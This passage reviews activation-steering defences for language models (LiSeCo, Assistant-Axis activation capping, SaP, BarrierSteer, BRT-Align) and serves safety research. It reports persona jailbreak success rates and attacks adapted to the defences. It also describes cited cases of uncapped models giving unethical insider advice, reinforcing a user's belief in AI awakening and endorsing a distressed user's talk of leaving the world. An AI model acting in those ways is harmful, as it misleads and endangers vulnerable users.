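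The generated text followed the setting only loosely. Lower settings produced a smaller share of toxic continuations in all three models, so an operator can use the setting to adjust toxicity. However, even the most extreme setting left some toxic text, and toxicity responded over a narrower range than sentiment did. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that a linear probe cannot always be used to control exactly a property that it can read. On openings that the model would have continued harmlessly, LiSeCo preserved the safety and naturalness of the output.

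The choice of openings probably makes the result look better than it is. Cheng and Amo Alonso picked the toxic half based on one unsteered continuation per opening, and some of these openings might have produced harmless text on a second try without steering. Their sampling setting leaves little to chance, so the effect should be small.

### Where the guarantee stops

LiSeCo's guarantee applies to hidden states. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that it extends to the text if the probe gives every possible state the same score that the outside classifier would give the finished text the model produces from that state. The probe consists of one weighted sum and a simple curve, but it would have to reproduce the combined effect of many non-linear layers, the choice of tokens and a second neural network, even for states that occur only because of steering. They acknowledge that such strong assumptions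 rarely hold in practice.

In one experiment, LiSeCo used probes trained to separate English from Spanish to push models toward Spanish, and a language classifier judged the output. When LiSeCo corrected every layer from layer 8 onward, the average probability of Spanish was 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.92 for Gemma. When it corrected only the last layer, the average was between 0.40 and 0.45 for all three models. The formula places the last layer's state on the Spanish side of the boundary in both cases. A state on the Spanish side just before the model picks a token can therefore still lead to a token in the wrong language.

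Unfamiliar inputs widened the gap for Gemma. Given snippets of computer code, Llama and Mistral mostly switched to Spanish in the comments and kept writing code, but Gemma's average fell to 0.29. It often wrote in other Romance languages, such as Portuguese or French, which the probe was not trained to separate from Spanish because its training data contained only Spanish and English. Steering with a toxicity probe could fail in a similar way, by moving a model away from the kind of toxicity in the probe's training data and into some other kind of bad text.

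LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and Gemma took several tokens to switch language. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend the method more for preventing unwanted text than for recovering from it.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

Activation capping instead limits how far a model can drift from its default character. Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, but users can talk the models into playing others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that measures how closely a model is keeping to the assistant character.

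Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, with five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that weren't, then averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the rest to get vectors for the roles. They did the same for answers in which the model behaved as itself.

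Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was within 3% of the range from the reviewer and consultant end. On the other leading directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

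The axis itself is simpler to compute:

v = (mean state of default answers) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

The difference of means is an ordinary steering vector, calculated separately at each layer. It points in much the same direction as the main component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the main component can differ in meaning between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, the main component did not clearly correspond to the Assistant.

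The axis matters for safety because many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) ask the model to play a villain. On a dataset of such jailbreaks, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without the jailbreak. In a separate experiment, the further a model had moved from the Assistant in its first answer, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question in its second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The correlation is moderate because harm also depends on which character the model plays. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the Assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers.

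The models also drifted in some ordinary conversations. In simulated chats, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether the model was conscious.

### The clamp is the same push

Activation capping sets a minimum τ for a state's component along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

If vᵀh is at least τ, the minimum is zero and the state passes through unchanged. Otherwise the rule adds (τ − vᵀh)v. Although it is called a "cap", the rule sets a lower limit on vᵀh, so it keeps the model from becoming too unlike the Assistant but doesn't limit how similar it can become.

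Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, shows algebraically that the new component is exactly τ when v has length 1. The result depends on that length, because with a v of length 2 the rule would raise vᵀh by four times the shortfall.

LiSeCo's formula turns into the clamp when w = v, ‖w‖ = 1 and the threshold b is τ:

θ = [(b − wᵀx)/‖w‖²] w becomes θ = (τ − vᵀh) v

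We can check this with the earlier numbers. Dividing w = (3, 4) by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The state (−1, 0.5) has a component of −0.2 along v, so a floor of 0.44 moves it by 0.64, the same push that LiSeCo made for p = 0.1. Lu and colleagues present capping as a clamp and do not derive it from an optimisation problem, but it is the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that meets its condition at a given layer.

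What differs is where the boundary comes from:

| | LiSeCo | Activation capping |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Weights of a trained toxicity probe | Default answers minus role-played answers |
| Threshold | A chosen toxicity probability | A percentile of components along the axis |
| Labels | Toxic or non-toxic | In character or not |
| Layers | Layer 8 onward, in the revised paper | 46–53 of 64 (Qwen), 56–71 of 80 (Llama) |

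To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured the components of 912,000 sampled answers, some by the default Assistant and some in other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. This is probably a demanding floor, because they seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end. That would explain why they describe the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th, and why they find the average Assistant answer near the 25th.

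With a floor at the Assistant's own average, about half of ordinary answers fall below it if they are spread evenly around that average. This estimate is rough because the clamp acts on single tokens, while the average is over whole answers. Still, it suggests that capping often changes normal text, though only slightly, because states near the floor need only a short push. Capping's good capability scores may be due more to the small size of its changes than to their rarity.

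Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful, so Lu and colleagues capped a block of neighbouring layers. A single cap presumably falls short because later layers can rebuild what it removes. As in LiSeCo, the push at each layer is the smallest for that layer considered on its own.

### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on Qwen and Llama. The best settings reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall capability scores. They measured capability on samples from four benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics), and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings slightly improved a few scores.

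The reduction is substantial, but if it is applied to the starting rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, between a quarter and just over a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The measured reduction may also be a little too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same evaluations. The slight improvements on benchmarks are even weaker evidence, since just running the models with a different software library changed scores by 2–3%.

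In both models, capping along the main component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the difference of means did. Two directions can therefore give noticeably different steering boundaries even when their cosine similarity is above 0.71.

Lu and colleagues also replayed four conversations with capping switched on:

- A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Without capping, it gave unethical advice for several turns, then drifted back toward the Assistant as the user asked ordinary how-to questions. With capping, it still accepted the role but refused harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.
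- A user became convinced that Qwen was awakening to consciousness. The uncapped model encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. The capped model hedged and steered the user toward healthier behaviour.
- A distressed user told Qwen about withdrawing from other people. The uncapped model promised to be a constant companion and missed a possible reference to suicide. The capped model offered support and suggested contact with others.
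- A user who had become attached to Llama talked about leaving the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped one recognised signs of serious distress.

These are striking improvements in situations that benchmarks seldom cover. But the examples were selected, and researchers or language models played the users. Each replay also reused the user's original messages, although a real person would probably have responded differently to the capped model's answers. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best way to respond to someone at risk.

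A user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mainly on the latest message. Lambert describes the problem that capping addresses as a slow drift that builds up turn by turn, but that drift could arise because the user's messages gradually become more intense, even if the model itself has little tendency to keep drifting. That would favour a filter like this one, which checks each state without any memory of the conversation.

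### A boundary around a character

Capping keeps a model within the range of typical Assistant behaviour, which overlaps with safe behaviour but isn't identical to it. The models gave a few harmful answers even without a jailbreak, presumably while still acting as the Assistant, and a floor on the axis can do little about those. Plenty of harmless text is also unlike the Assistant. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping probably interferes with fiction and other creative writing, an effect that none of the four benchmarks would detect.

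Lu and colleagues think that probably no single linear direction fully captures the Assistant. For example, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so any floor that corrects the demon also corrects the angel by about the same amount. Treating them differently would take at least one more boundary.

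## Correcting for several boundaries or a curved one

A formula gives the shortest correction for one flat boundary. With two, fixing one violation can cause another. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and is safe when x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The state (−1, −2) breaks both conditions. The shortest move to x = 0 gives (0, −2), and the shortest move from there to y = x gives (−1, −1), which breaks x ≥ 0 again. Repeating the two moves halves the remaining distance each time but never reaches the nearest safe point, the corner (0, 0). If a boundary is curved, the direction of the shortest correction also depends on the state.

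SaP, the 2025 polytope method, uses gradient descent to search for a nearby safe state. BarrierSteer (2026) solves an easier problem about the step from one token to the next.

### SaP's search for a nearby safe state

If a hidden state h lies outside any of the facets, SaP looks for a replacement h' that solves

minimise ‖h' − h‖₁, subject to h' satisfying every facet

The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, adds up the absolute changes in all the coordinates. LiSeCo uses the L2 norm instead, which is ordinary Euclidean length. The two favour different corrections, as the earlier example with w = (3, 4) shows. There, the score wᵀx had to rise by 3.20:

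| Norm minimised | Correction | L1 length | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.38, 0.51) | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| L1 | (0, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The L1 solution normally changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, where each unit of change raises the score most. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, the L2 solution would change nearly all of them slightly. Which solution is gentler depends on how the rest of the model responds, which neither norm measures.

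SaP does not solve this problem exactly. Chen and colleagues turn the constraints into penalties and take a limited number of gradient steps, 100 in the settings they list. When Tran and colleagues reran SaP, they minimised

‖h' − h‖₁/d + 0.0001 · Σ v_k(h') + λ · Σ max(0, v_k(h'))

Here d is the number of coordinates, and v_k is the violation of facet k (negative inside the facet). They set λ to 2 and the step size to 0.01.

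The search can fail for a state with one coordinate and one facet, h ≥ 0. If the state starts at −1, the penalty moves it up by 0.02 per step and the distance term pulls it back by 0.01, so it reaches the boundary after about 100 steps. If it starts at −3, the search reaches its step limit near −2, where the state is still unsafe. With λ = 0.5, the state would hardly move, because moving would increase the distance term more than it reduced the penalty.

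The search can also move the state farther than necessary. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, dividing by d makes the penalty for leaving the original state very weak, and the middle term still rewards moving deeper inside the facets after the state satisfies them all. The result is therefore neither exactly minimal nor exactly safe, and the L1 norm may have little influence on it.

Tran and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ from 1 to 20 on Gemma-2-9B, but the average attack success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. They attribute this to SaP's linear facets and the limits of its optimisation. They kept the number of steps and the step size fixed, so the test cannot separate these two causes.

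In Chen and colleagues' results given earlier, SaP stopped nearly all attacks on Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B but let through an average of 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Most of that average comes from one attack adapted to the defence, which succeeded every time. The other eight attacks each succeeded less than 1.5% of the time.

### What a barrier function requires

A control barrier function b has to do more than be non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. It also has to make safety achievable. At every state, some available control must keep b from falling too fast or, if b is already negative, make it rise fast enough. If the control u is simply the velocity of the state h, this condition is

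∇b(h)ᵀu + αb(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction in which b rises fastest, so the first term is the rate at which b changes as the state moves. The constant α is positive. With α = 0.1, b may fall at a rate of up to 0.2 when it equals 2, up to 0.05 when it equals 0.5, and not at all when it equals 0. The state therefore has to approach the boundary more slowly as it gets closer. If b is −2, it has to rise at a rate of at least 0.2.

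A neural network trained to separate safe from unsafe states may not qualify, because no velocity can meet the condition where b is negative and its gradient is zero. BarrierSteer's training loss does nothing to prevent such points.

### A correction to the step

Tran and colleagues apply this condition to text by treating the difference between two consecutive hidden states, u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}, as the model's velocity. If every barrier is non-negative at the new state h_t, BarrierSteer leaves it alone. Otherwise, it solves

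minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to ∇b_k(h_t)ᵀu + αb_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every barrier k

and replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. The constraints are linear in u even when the boundary is curved, since the program uses only the value and slope of each barrier at one point.

With one barrier, the solution is a projection much like LiSeCo's. Writing g for ∇b(h_t) and b for b(h_t), the corrected state is

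h_t + [max(0, −gᵀu₀ − αb) / ‖g‖²] g

The term −gᵀu₀ estimates how much the model's own step lowered the barrier, and −αb is a fraction α of the current violation. BarrierSteer therefore reverses the estimated drop and raises the barrier slightly further. The distance to the safe set affects the correction only through −αb, which is usually small.

The simplest barrier, b(h) = h, makes the consequences visible. States are safe from 0 upward, and α is 0.01:

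| Previous state | Proposed state | Corrected state | Nearest safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −5 | −5.1 | −4.949 | 0 |

For the move from 0.5 to −1, the condition requires u ≥ 0.01, so BarrierSteer cancels the whole step and adds 0.01. This is a correction of 1.51, although 1 would have been enough to reach safety. For the move from −2 to −1, the state is already rising faster than required, so BarrierSteer changes nothing even though −1 is unsafe. In the last case, the state is 5.1 away from safety, but BarrierSteer corrects it by only about 0.15.

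"Minimal" here means the smallest deviation from the model's own step among steps that meet the rate condition, not the smallest distance to safety. The first version of the paper (February 2026) evaluated the barrier at the previous state, as is normal in control theory. That method would give 0.495 instead of 0.51 in the first case and still leave the second unchanged.

At the start of an answer, the published algorithm compares the prompt's hidden state with itself, so u₀ is zero and there is no fall to undo. If the prompt has already brought the model to −2, the first correction at α = 0.01 is only 0.02.

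In most uses of barrier functions, a larger α gives the system more freedom inside the safe set, because b may fall faster. BarrierSteer solves its program only when the proposed state is already unsafe, so a larger α only pushes the state back harder. With α = 1, the move from 0.5 to −1 ends at 1.5. Waiting until the proposed state is unsafe also removes the gradual braking that makes barrier filters gentle in cars. A token can lower b from 10 to 0.1 without correction, whereas the closest-action filter in the racing experiment began to act well before the margin ran out.

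### Merging barriers into one

BarrierSteer usually has several barriers to satisfy, and Tran and colleagues compare three ways of combining them. They can solve the quadratic program with all the constraints, keep only the two most violated, or merge everything into one smooth function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ b_k(h))

This "log-sum-exp" formula approximates the smallest of the barrier values. If two barriers have values 1 and 2, B is 0.69 for κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 for κ = 100. B never exceeds the smallest value, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every barrier is non-negative. Merging the barriers leaves only one constraint, so the single-barrier formula applies. Tran and colleagues recommend this version and normally use κ = 100.

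The approximation is conservative by up to ln(K)/κ for K barriers. With four barriers and κ = 100, the error is at most 0.014. A small κ can make the error very large, which matters for one of the paper's best results.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the merged barrier B and rests on local assumptions. The barriers must have continuous gradients, and the hidden state must change smoothly enough from one token to the next for the simple velocity model to describe it well. Let h and h' be the states before and after a controlled step. If B(h) ≥ 0, then

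B(h') ≥ B(h)e^(−α)

so the state stays in the safe set. If B(h) is negative, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size. At α = 0.01, this is a reduction of only about 1% per token, so the theorem guarantees that the violation halves within about 69 tokens. At α = 0.1, halving takes about seven.

The February version of *BarrierSteer* claimed that a state starting in the safe set would remain there for the whole generation, and called this a safety guarantee for the language model. In the revised paper, however, Tran and colleagues state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee about text and that a single correction may not land in the safe set. In the conference abstract, they also make the guarantees conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property.

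Even for hidden states, the guarantee depends heavily on the local assumptions. The proof assumes the barrier is evaluated at the state where the step begins, but the algorithm evaluates it at the next token's state, which may be far away. Suppose states are safe between −1 and 1, with b(h) = 1 − h², and the model moves from 3 to −2. At −2, b is −3 and its slope is 4, so with α = 0.01 the program requires a step u ≥ 0.0075. It therefore replaces the move to −2 with a step to 3.0075, where b is about −8, so the corrected state is much less safe than the proposed one. The theorem excludes such jumps by assumption, but the algorithm doesn't check for them.

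### How well BarrierSteer blocks attacks

The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for the nine kinds of attack in Tran and colleagues' tests on held-out behaviours:

| Model | No defence | Activation addition | Directional ablation | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 19.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
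| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 19.1 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

BarrierSteer had the lowest attack success rate on all four models. SaP roughly halved the rate on Ministral-8B but did not help Llama-2-7B, in contrast to Chen and colleagues' results. Simply adding safety reminders to the prompt did better than SaP on both models (20.25% and 3.22%), but much worse than BarrierSteer on Ministral-8B.

BarrierSteer's averages can hide differences between training runs. On Ministral-8B, its mean attack success rate over five runs is 0.83%, with a standard deviation of 1.86 points. Since rates can't be negative, four of the runs must have had a rate of zero and the fifth about 4.2%. In that fifth run, one kind of attack succeeded about a third of the time. A developer who trains the barriers only once could therefore get a noticeably weaker defence than the average suggests.

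Most of the correction's effect on Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B probably comes from cancelling steps that lower the barrier. At α = 0.001, a state has to recover only about 0.1% of its violation per token, yet attack success fell from 23.9% to 0.2% on Qwen2-1.5B and from 19.5% to 3.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Recovery this slow can hardly explain such large reductions. The same setting was not enough for Ministral-8B, where attack success was still 18.2%, with a standard deviation of 25.

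### Attacks adapted to the defence

BarrierSteer was much less reliable against attacks optimised while it was switched on. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapted attack succeeded 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs, compared with 70% for the undefended model. Directional ablation did better, at 32%, but with the large loss of mathematical ability described earlier. The attack success rates with BarrierSteer on the other models were 24.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, 19.6% for Ministral-8B and 1.6% for Llama-2-7B.

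The 53% for Gemma corresponds to α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the setting named in the paper's main text, the nine ordinary attacks failed every time, but the adapted attack succeeded 73% of the time. That is slightly more often than with no defence, but the difference could be noise, since the adapted attack succeeded 64% of the time in one of Tran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma with α = 0.2 and κ = 100, and 54% in another with the same settings.

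A stronger push did not solve the problem on Gemma, where adapted attacks still succeeded 67% of the time at α = 1. On two other models, raising α from 0.001 to 1 greatly reduced adapted attack success, from 56.8% to 2.7% on Qwen2-1.5B and from 74.4% to 7.3% on Ministral-8B, but it considerably impaired ordinary use. The difference may arise because Gemma's barriers miss some of the harmful states that an adapted attack can find, which raising α cannot fix. Tran and colleagues warn against treating a near-zero success rate for ordinary attacks as absolute robustness.

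### The same trigger with a fixed push

As mentioned earlier, BarrierSteer's trigger was much less effective when Tran and colleagues paired it with a fixed correction. The table gives average success rates for the nine ordinary attacks on Gemma-2-9B, against 19.50% with no defence:

| Correction | Applied to every state | Applied only when the barriers detect danger |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 19.00% | 18.17% |
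| Directional ablation | 13.61% | 12.50% |
| BarrierSteer | – | 0.00% |

The fixed operations were no less effective when applied only to detected states, so changing the other states had no safety benefit. They blocked about a third of the successful attacks, while computing the direction and size of the push from the current state blocked all of them.

The comparison covers only one steering vector, which Tran and colleagues added at a strength of 1 without adjusting its length. A stronger or better-chosen vector might have narrowed the gap. This is worth testing because a fixed vector, added only when a good trigger fires, is easier to build and inspect than a correction that follows the slope of a neural network.

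### Combining 14 risk categories

Separate barriers let a developer add protection against a new kind of harm without retraining the language model or the existing barriers. The 14 category barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, described earlier, are an example. How much they reduced the harmful rate, which was 22.8% without steering, depended heavily on how Tran and colleagues combined them:

| Barriers used | Harmful answers |
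|---|---|
| One at a time (average) | 4.7% |
| The two most violated | 10.6% |
| All, as separate constraints | 1.8% |
| All, merged into B | 0.86% |

Using the two most violated barriers was worse than using a typical barrier alone. In the February version, Tran and colleagues suggest that this rule fails to account for interactions between overlapping boundaries. A simpler explanation may be that the barriers' scores are not on a common scale. Each barrier was trained separately, with a loss that mainly controls the sign of its output, so a score of −3 from one need not be worse than −1 from another. The rule could therefore just be selecting the barriers whose scores tend to be largest in magnitude.

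The merged result looks best, but the corrections behind it may have been very large. For this test, Tran and colleagues set κ to 0.01 instead of 100. With 14 barriers, the merging formula then subtracts ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264 from their typical value, so a state that violates its barriers by 1 gets a merged score of about −265. They also used α = 1, which requires the step to make up the whole deficit, as estimated from the local slope. If their code follows the published formula, the correction is sized for a violation of 265 rather than 1, and is far from minimal in any useful sense.

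Tran and colleagues' tests of κ are consistent with this. The harmful rate was between 0.7% and 1.2% for κ from 0.01 to 0.2, but between 7.6% and 9.0% for κ from 2 to 50, where B is much closer to the true minimum. They instead attribute the advantage of a small κ to the correction responding to all the categories rather than just the worst one. This is probably part of the explanation, because treating all the barriers as separate constraints also worked well, without any such offset. But it does not explain why the rough approximation beat the exact program, which a longer push could explain.

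Such a push might also do a lot of damage. On Gemma-2-9B, with only four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 27 percentage points. For the 14 merged barriers, Tran and colleagues report only the share of harmful answers. The 0.86% is therefore good evidence that separately trained barriers can suppress harm when combined, but it doesn't show whether they can do so without much damage.

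### Speed

SaP's 100 gradient steps make each correction slow. On Qwen2-1.5B, SaP took 140 to 191 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for BarrierSteer's merged version, which evaluates the barriers and their combined gradient in one pass. The gap is smaller for complete answers, presumably because both methods leave many tokens unsteered. Generating answers to one set of harmful requests took 35.3 seconds without steering, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP.

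Merging saves more time as developers add barriers. In a test with smaller barrier networks, going from 4 to 60 barriers raised the merged version's time per token from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds. When BarrierSteer instead solved the quadratic program with every barrier as a separate constraint, the time rose from 25 to 275 milliseconds, which is longer than SaP took with its 30 facets.

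## Forecasting unsafe text and steering before it appears

BarrierSteer and SaP forecast the rest of an answer only indirectly, through the labels they copy to every token. BRT-Align, which Karnik and Bansal introduced in September 2025, trains a small network, the value function, to forecast the lowest safety score still to come. If the forecast is too low, the method changes the hidden state, ideally before any harmful text appears. The idea of steering by a learned forecast comes from RE-Control, a 2024 method for improving answers in general.

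### RE-Control climbs a forecast

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, start from a reward model, a network that scores finished answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sample answers from the unsteered model and train a value function V to predict the final reward r from the state s_t of an unfinished answer:

- at the last token: V(s_t) = r
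- at every earlier token: V(s_t) = the expected value of V(s_{t+1})

While the model writes, RE-Control starts from a correction of u = 0 and repeats

u ← u + η∇V(s_t + u)

a fixed number of times for each token. Each repetition moves the state a little way along the gradient, toward a better forecast. The stated goal is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on ‖u‖². In practice, Kong and colleagues leave out the penalty and keep u small with a small step size η and few repetitions.

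RE-Control has no trigger, so it changes the hidden state at every token, even in an answer that is going well. It is therefore not least-restrictive, although it is designed to keep its changes small.

The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 rated Vicuna-7B's steered answers above the human-preferred ones 75.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% without steering, 64.3% with a fixed push and 66.0% with an instruction in the prompt. For Falcon-7B, steering raised the figure from 42.3% to 58.0%. Each figure comes from 300 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but gains of 16 to 18 points are unlikely to be chance. Larger steps eventually lowered the reward, and the text became incoherent when Kong and colleagues pushed the hidden states too far.

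In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) reran RE-Control with its official code. With Vicuna-7B on the same dataset, its win rate was 73.3% to 85.4% across three judge models. This is in line with the original result, but they did not test the unsteered model, so they could not check the reported gain over it. They also trained the value function to rank preferred answers above rejected ones, which raised the win rate by about one point or less on this model. As in the original study, the reward peaked at a moderate steering strength and then declined.

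### The backward reachable tube

BRT-Align forecasts safety instead of general quality, and the worst moment of an answer instead of its end. It needs a safety score ℓ(z) for each hidden state z. Karnik and Bansal get this from a classifier of offensive language, which others had trained on about 58 million tweets. The classifier reads the text up to token t and returns a probability c that it is offensive, and

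ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c

Text with an 80% probability of being offensive therefore scores −0.3. The failure set contains the states with a score of zero or less.

The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which generation will enter the failure set at some point before it ends. Control engineers find such tubes by working backward from failures. For a model that runs without steering, the value function is

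V(z_t) = the minimum of ℓ(z_τ) over all τ from t to the end

and the tube contains every state with V(z) ≤ 0.

Control theory normally uses a smaller tube, which contains only the states from which no controller could prevent failure. Karnik and Bansal also write down this definition, but they train their value function for the unsteered model. Suppose the car from the earlier example, which needs 56 metres to stop, is 100 metres from the wall and the driver is not going to brake. The unsteered tube includes this state, but the smaller tube does not, because braking would still prevent the crash.

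Under Hsu and colleagues' strict definition, a least-restrictive filter would intervene only at the edge of the smaller tube. BRT-Align is designed to intervene as soon as it predicts a failure. This extra caution is sensible for text because nobody can calculate the last point at which correcting a hidden state would still work.

### Two ways to train the forecast

Karnik and Bansal train the value function in two ways. One uses a Bellman recursion, a rule that defines the value of each state through the value of the next:

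- at the last token: V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T)
- at every earlier token: V(z_t) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z_t) + γ · min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}))

Because V uses the minimum, states that come before a bad score also get a bad value. The constant γ is 0.99, so V is close to the true minimum. The simpler alternative gives every state the final score, V(z_t) = ℓ(z_T).

Suppose an answer starts harmlessly, turns offensive, and then recovers, with scores of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3. The two rules give these training targets:

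| Token | Safety score ℓ | Bellman rule | Final-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.19 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The Bellman rule flags the start of the answer, while the final-score rule flags nothing, not even the offensive token. If the scores came in the order 0.4, 0.3, −0.2, both rules would flag every token. They treat the start differently only when an answer turns offensive and then becomes safe again. This may be uncommon here, because the classifier scores all the text so far, and an early insult normally still lowers the final score.

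Setting γ below 1 makes training more stable, but it also limits how far ahead the Bellman rule can be used to predict unsafe text. Suppose γ is 0.99, every token before an insult scores 0.5, and the insult scores −0.5. The target k tokens before the insult is then 0.5 − 0.99^k, which is negative only up to 68 tokens ahead. With a threshold of zero, even a perfectly trained network would therefore miss an insult 100 tokens away.

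Both versions use a network that takes the hidden state at layer 20 as input and has two hidden layers, of 16,384 and 64 units. Karnik and Bansal train both versions on the language models' own answers to prompts from BeaverTails, giving unsafe answers 2 to 32 times the normal weight because they are rare. They start the Bellman version from the trained weights of the final-score version, which affects how to interpret their comparison with RE-Control.

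### How minimal is the correction?

Once it has a value function, BRT-Align applies this filter to each state:

- if V(z) > α: change nothing
- otherwise: sample perturbations ε with length at most R, and add the one that gives the highest V(z + ε)

The threshold α sets how early the filter acts. For Qwen2-1.5B, Karnik and Bansal chose α = 0.3, so the filter acts once the forecast probability of offensive text reaches 20%.

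This rule picks the safest point it finds, not the smallest sufficient change, so the paper's word "minimally" does not fit. Suppose a state has one coordinate, with V(z) = 0.01z, α = 0 and R = 100. A state at −1 needs a push of just over 1, but the filter moves it as far as it can, by nearly 100. A state at 0.1 gets no push. In Borquez and colleagues' terms, this is a plain least-restrictive filter, not a smooth one.

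The permitted pushes are also large. Karnik and Bansal list the greatest length of any layer-20 state for each model, which one can compare with the radius they chose for the Bellman version:

| Model | Longest hidden state | Radius R | R as a share of the longest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80 | 100 | 125% |
| Falcon-7B | 117.5 | 120 | 102% |
| Ministral-8B | 218 | 80 | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14,144 | 4,000 | 28% |
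| Llama2-7B | 3,024 | 120 | 4% |

On Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, the push can be longer than any hidden state in the data. Adding a push of length 100 at right angles to a state of length 80 gives a state of length 128, turned about 51 degrees from the original. For Llama2-7B, the radius R is only 4% of the longest state's length, but a few outlier tokens may inflate that maximum. If a typical Llama2-7B state were a tenth as long as the longest one, R would be about 40% of its length. Because the table compares R with the longest state, its shares are the lowest possible relative sizes for a push of length R.

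The filter could pick a short perturbation, but random sampling makes this unlikely. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states have 1,536 coordinates, and a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of that dimension has about a 2 in 10 million chance of being shorter than 99% of the radius. Karnik and Bansal do not report how they distribute their samples or how many they draw. If they sample uniformly, practically every correction has a length close to R.

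Most of that length probably does nothing to improve the forecast. A random push of length 100 in 1,536 dimensions typically moves the state only about 2.6 along any given direction, and the best of 100 such pushes moves it about 6.4. If V is roughly linear over the ball, a push of length 6.4 straight along its gradient would improve the forecast as much as the best of those 100 pushes. The rest of the random push would have little effect on the forecast, but it could still affect the language model's output.

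Karnik and Bansal also tuned the radius R, choosing the values of α and R with the highest sum of safety, coherence and diversity scores on the BeaverTails test set. For Llama2-7B, Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best radius was the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have scored higher. This procedure favors a small correction only when a large one makes the text noticeably less coherent or diverse.

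A minimal-change version would need only a different selection rule, such as the closest-safe-sample rule that Tabbara and colleagues use for robots. For text, the samples would have to lie at a range of distances, or the closest one would still be about R away. The method could also aim for a sufficient score instead of the highest. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a value function this way to give text a chosen intensity of some attribute. Karnik and Bansal suggest smoother filters as future work, to reduce the loss of coherence they saw on some models.

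### What the forecast takes for granted

The simplified model of text generation described earlier assumes greedy decoding (always picking the most probable token), so each prompt has one answer. Karnik and Bansal describe V as the "worst-case" evolution of the text, but it covers only the worst moment of that one answer and ignores the other answers the model might give. Suppose a model samples its tokens at random, and one in 100 continuations reaches −0.4 while the others stay at 0.4. The worst case is −0.4, but a network trained to predict the average would output 0.392 and would not flag the risk.

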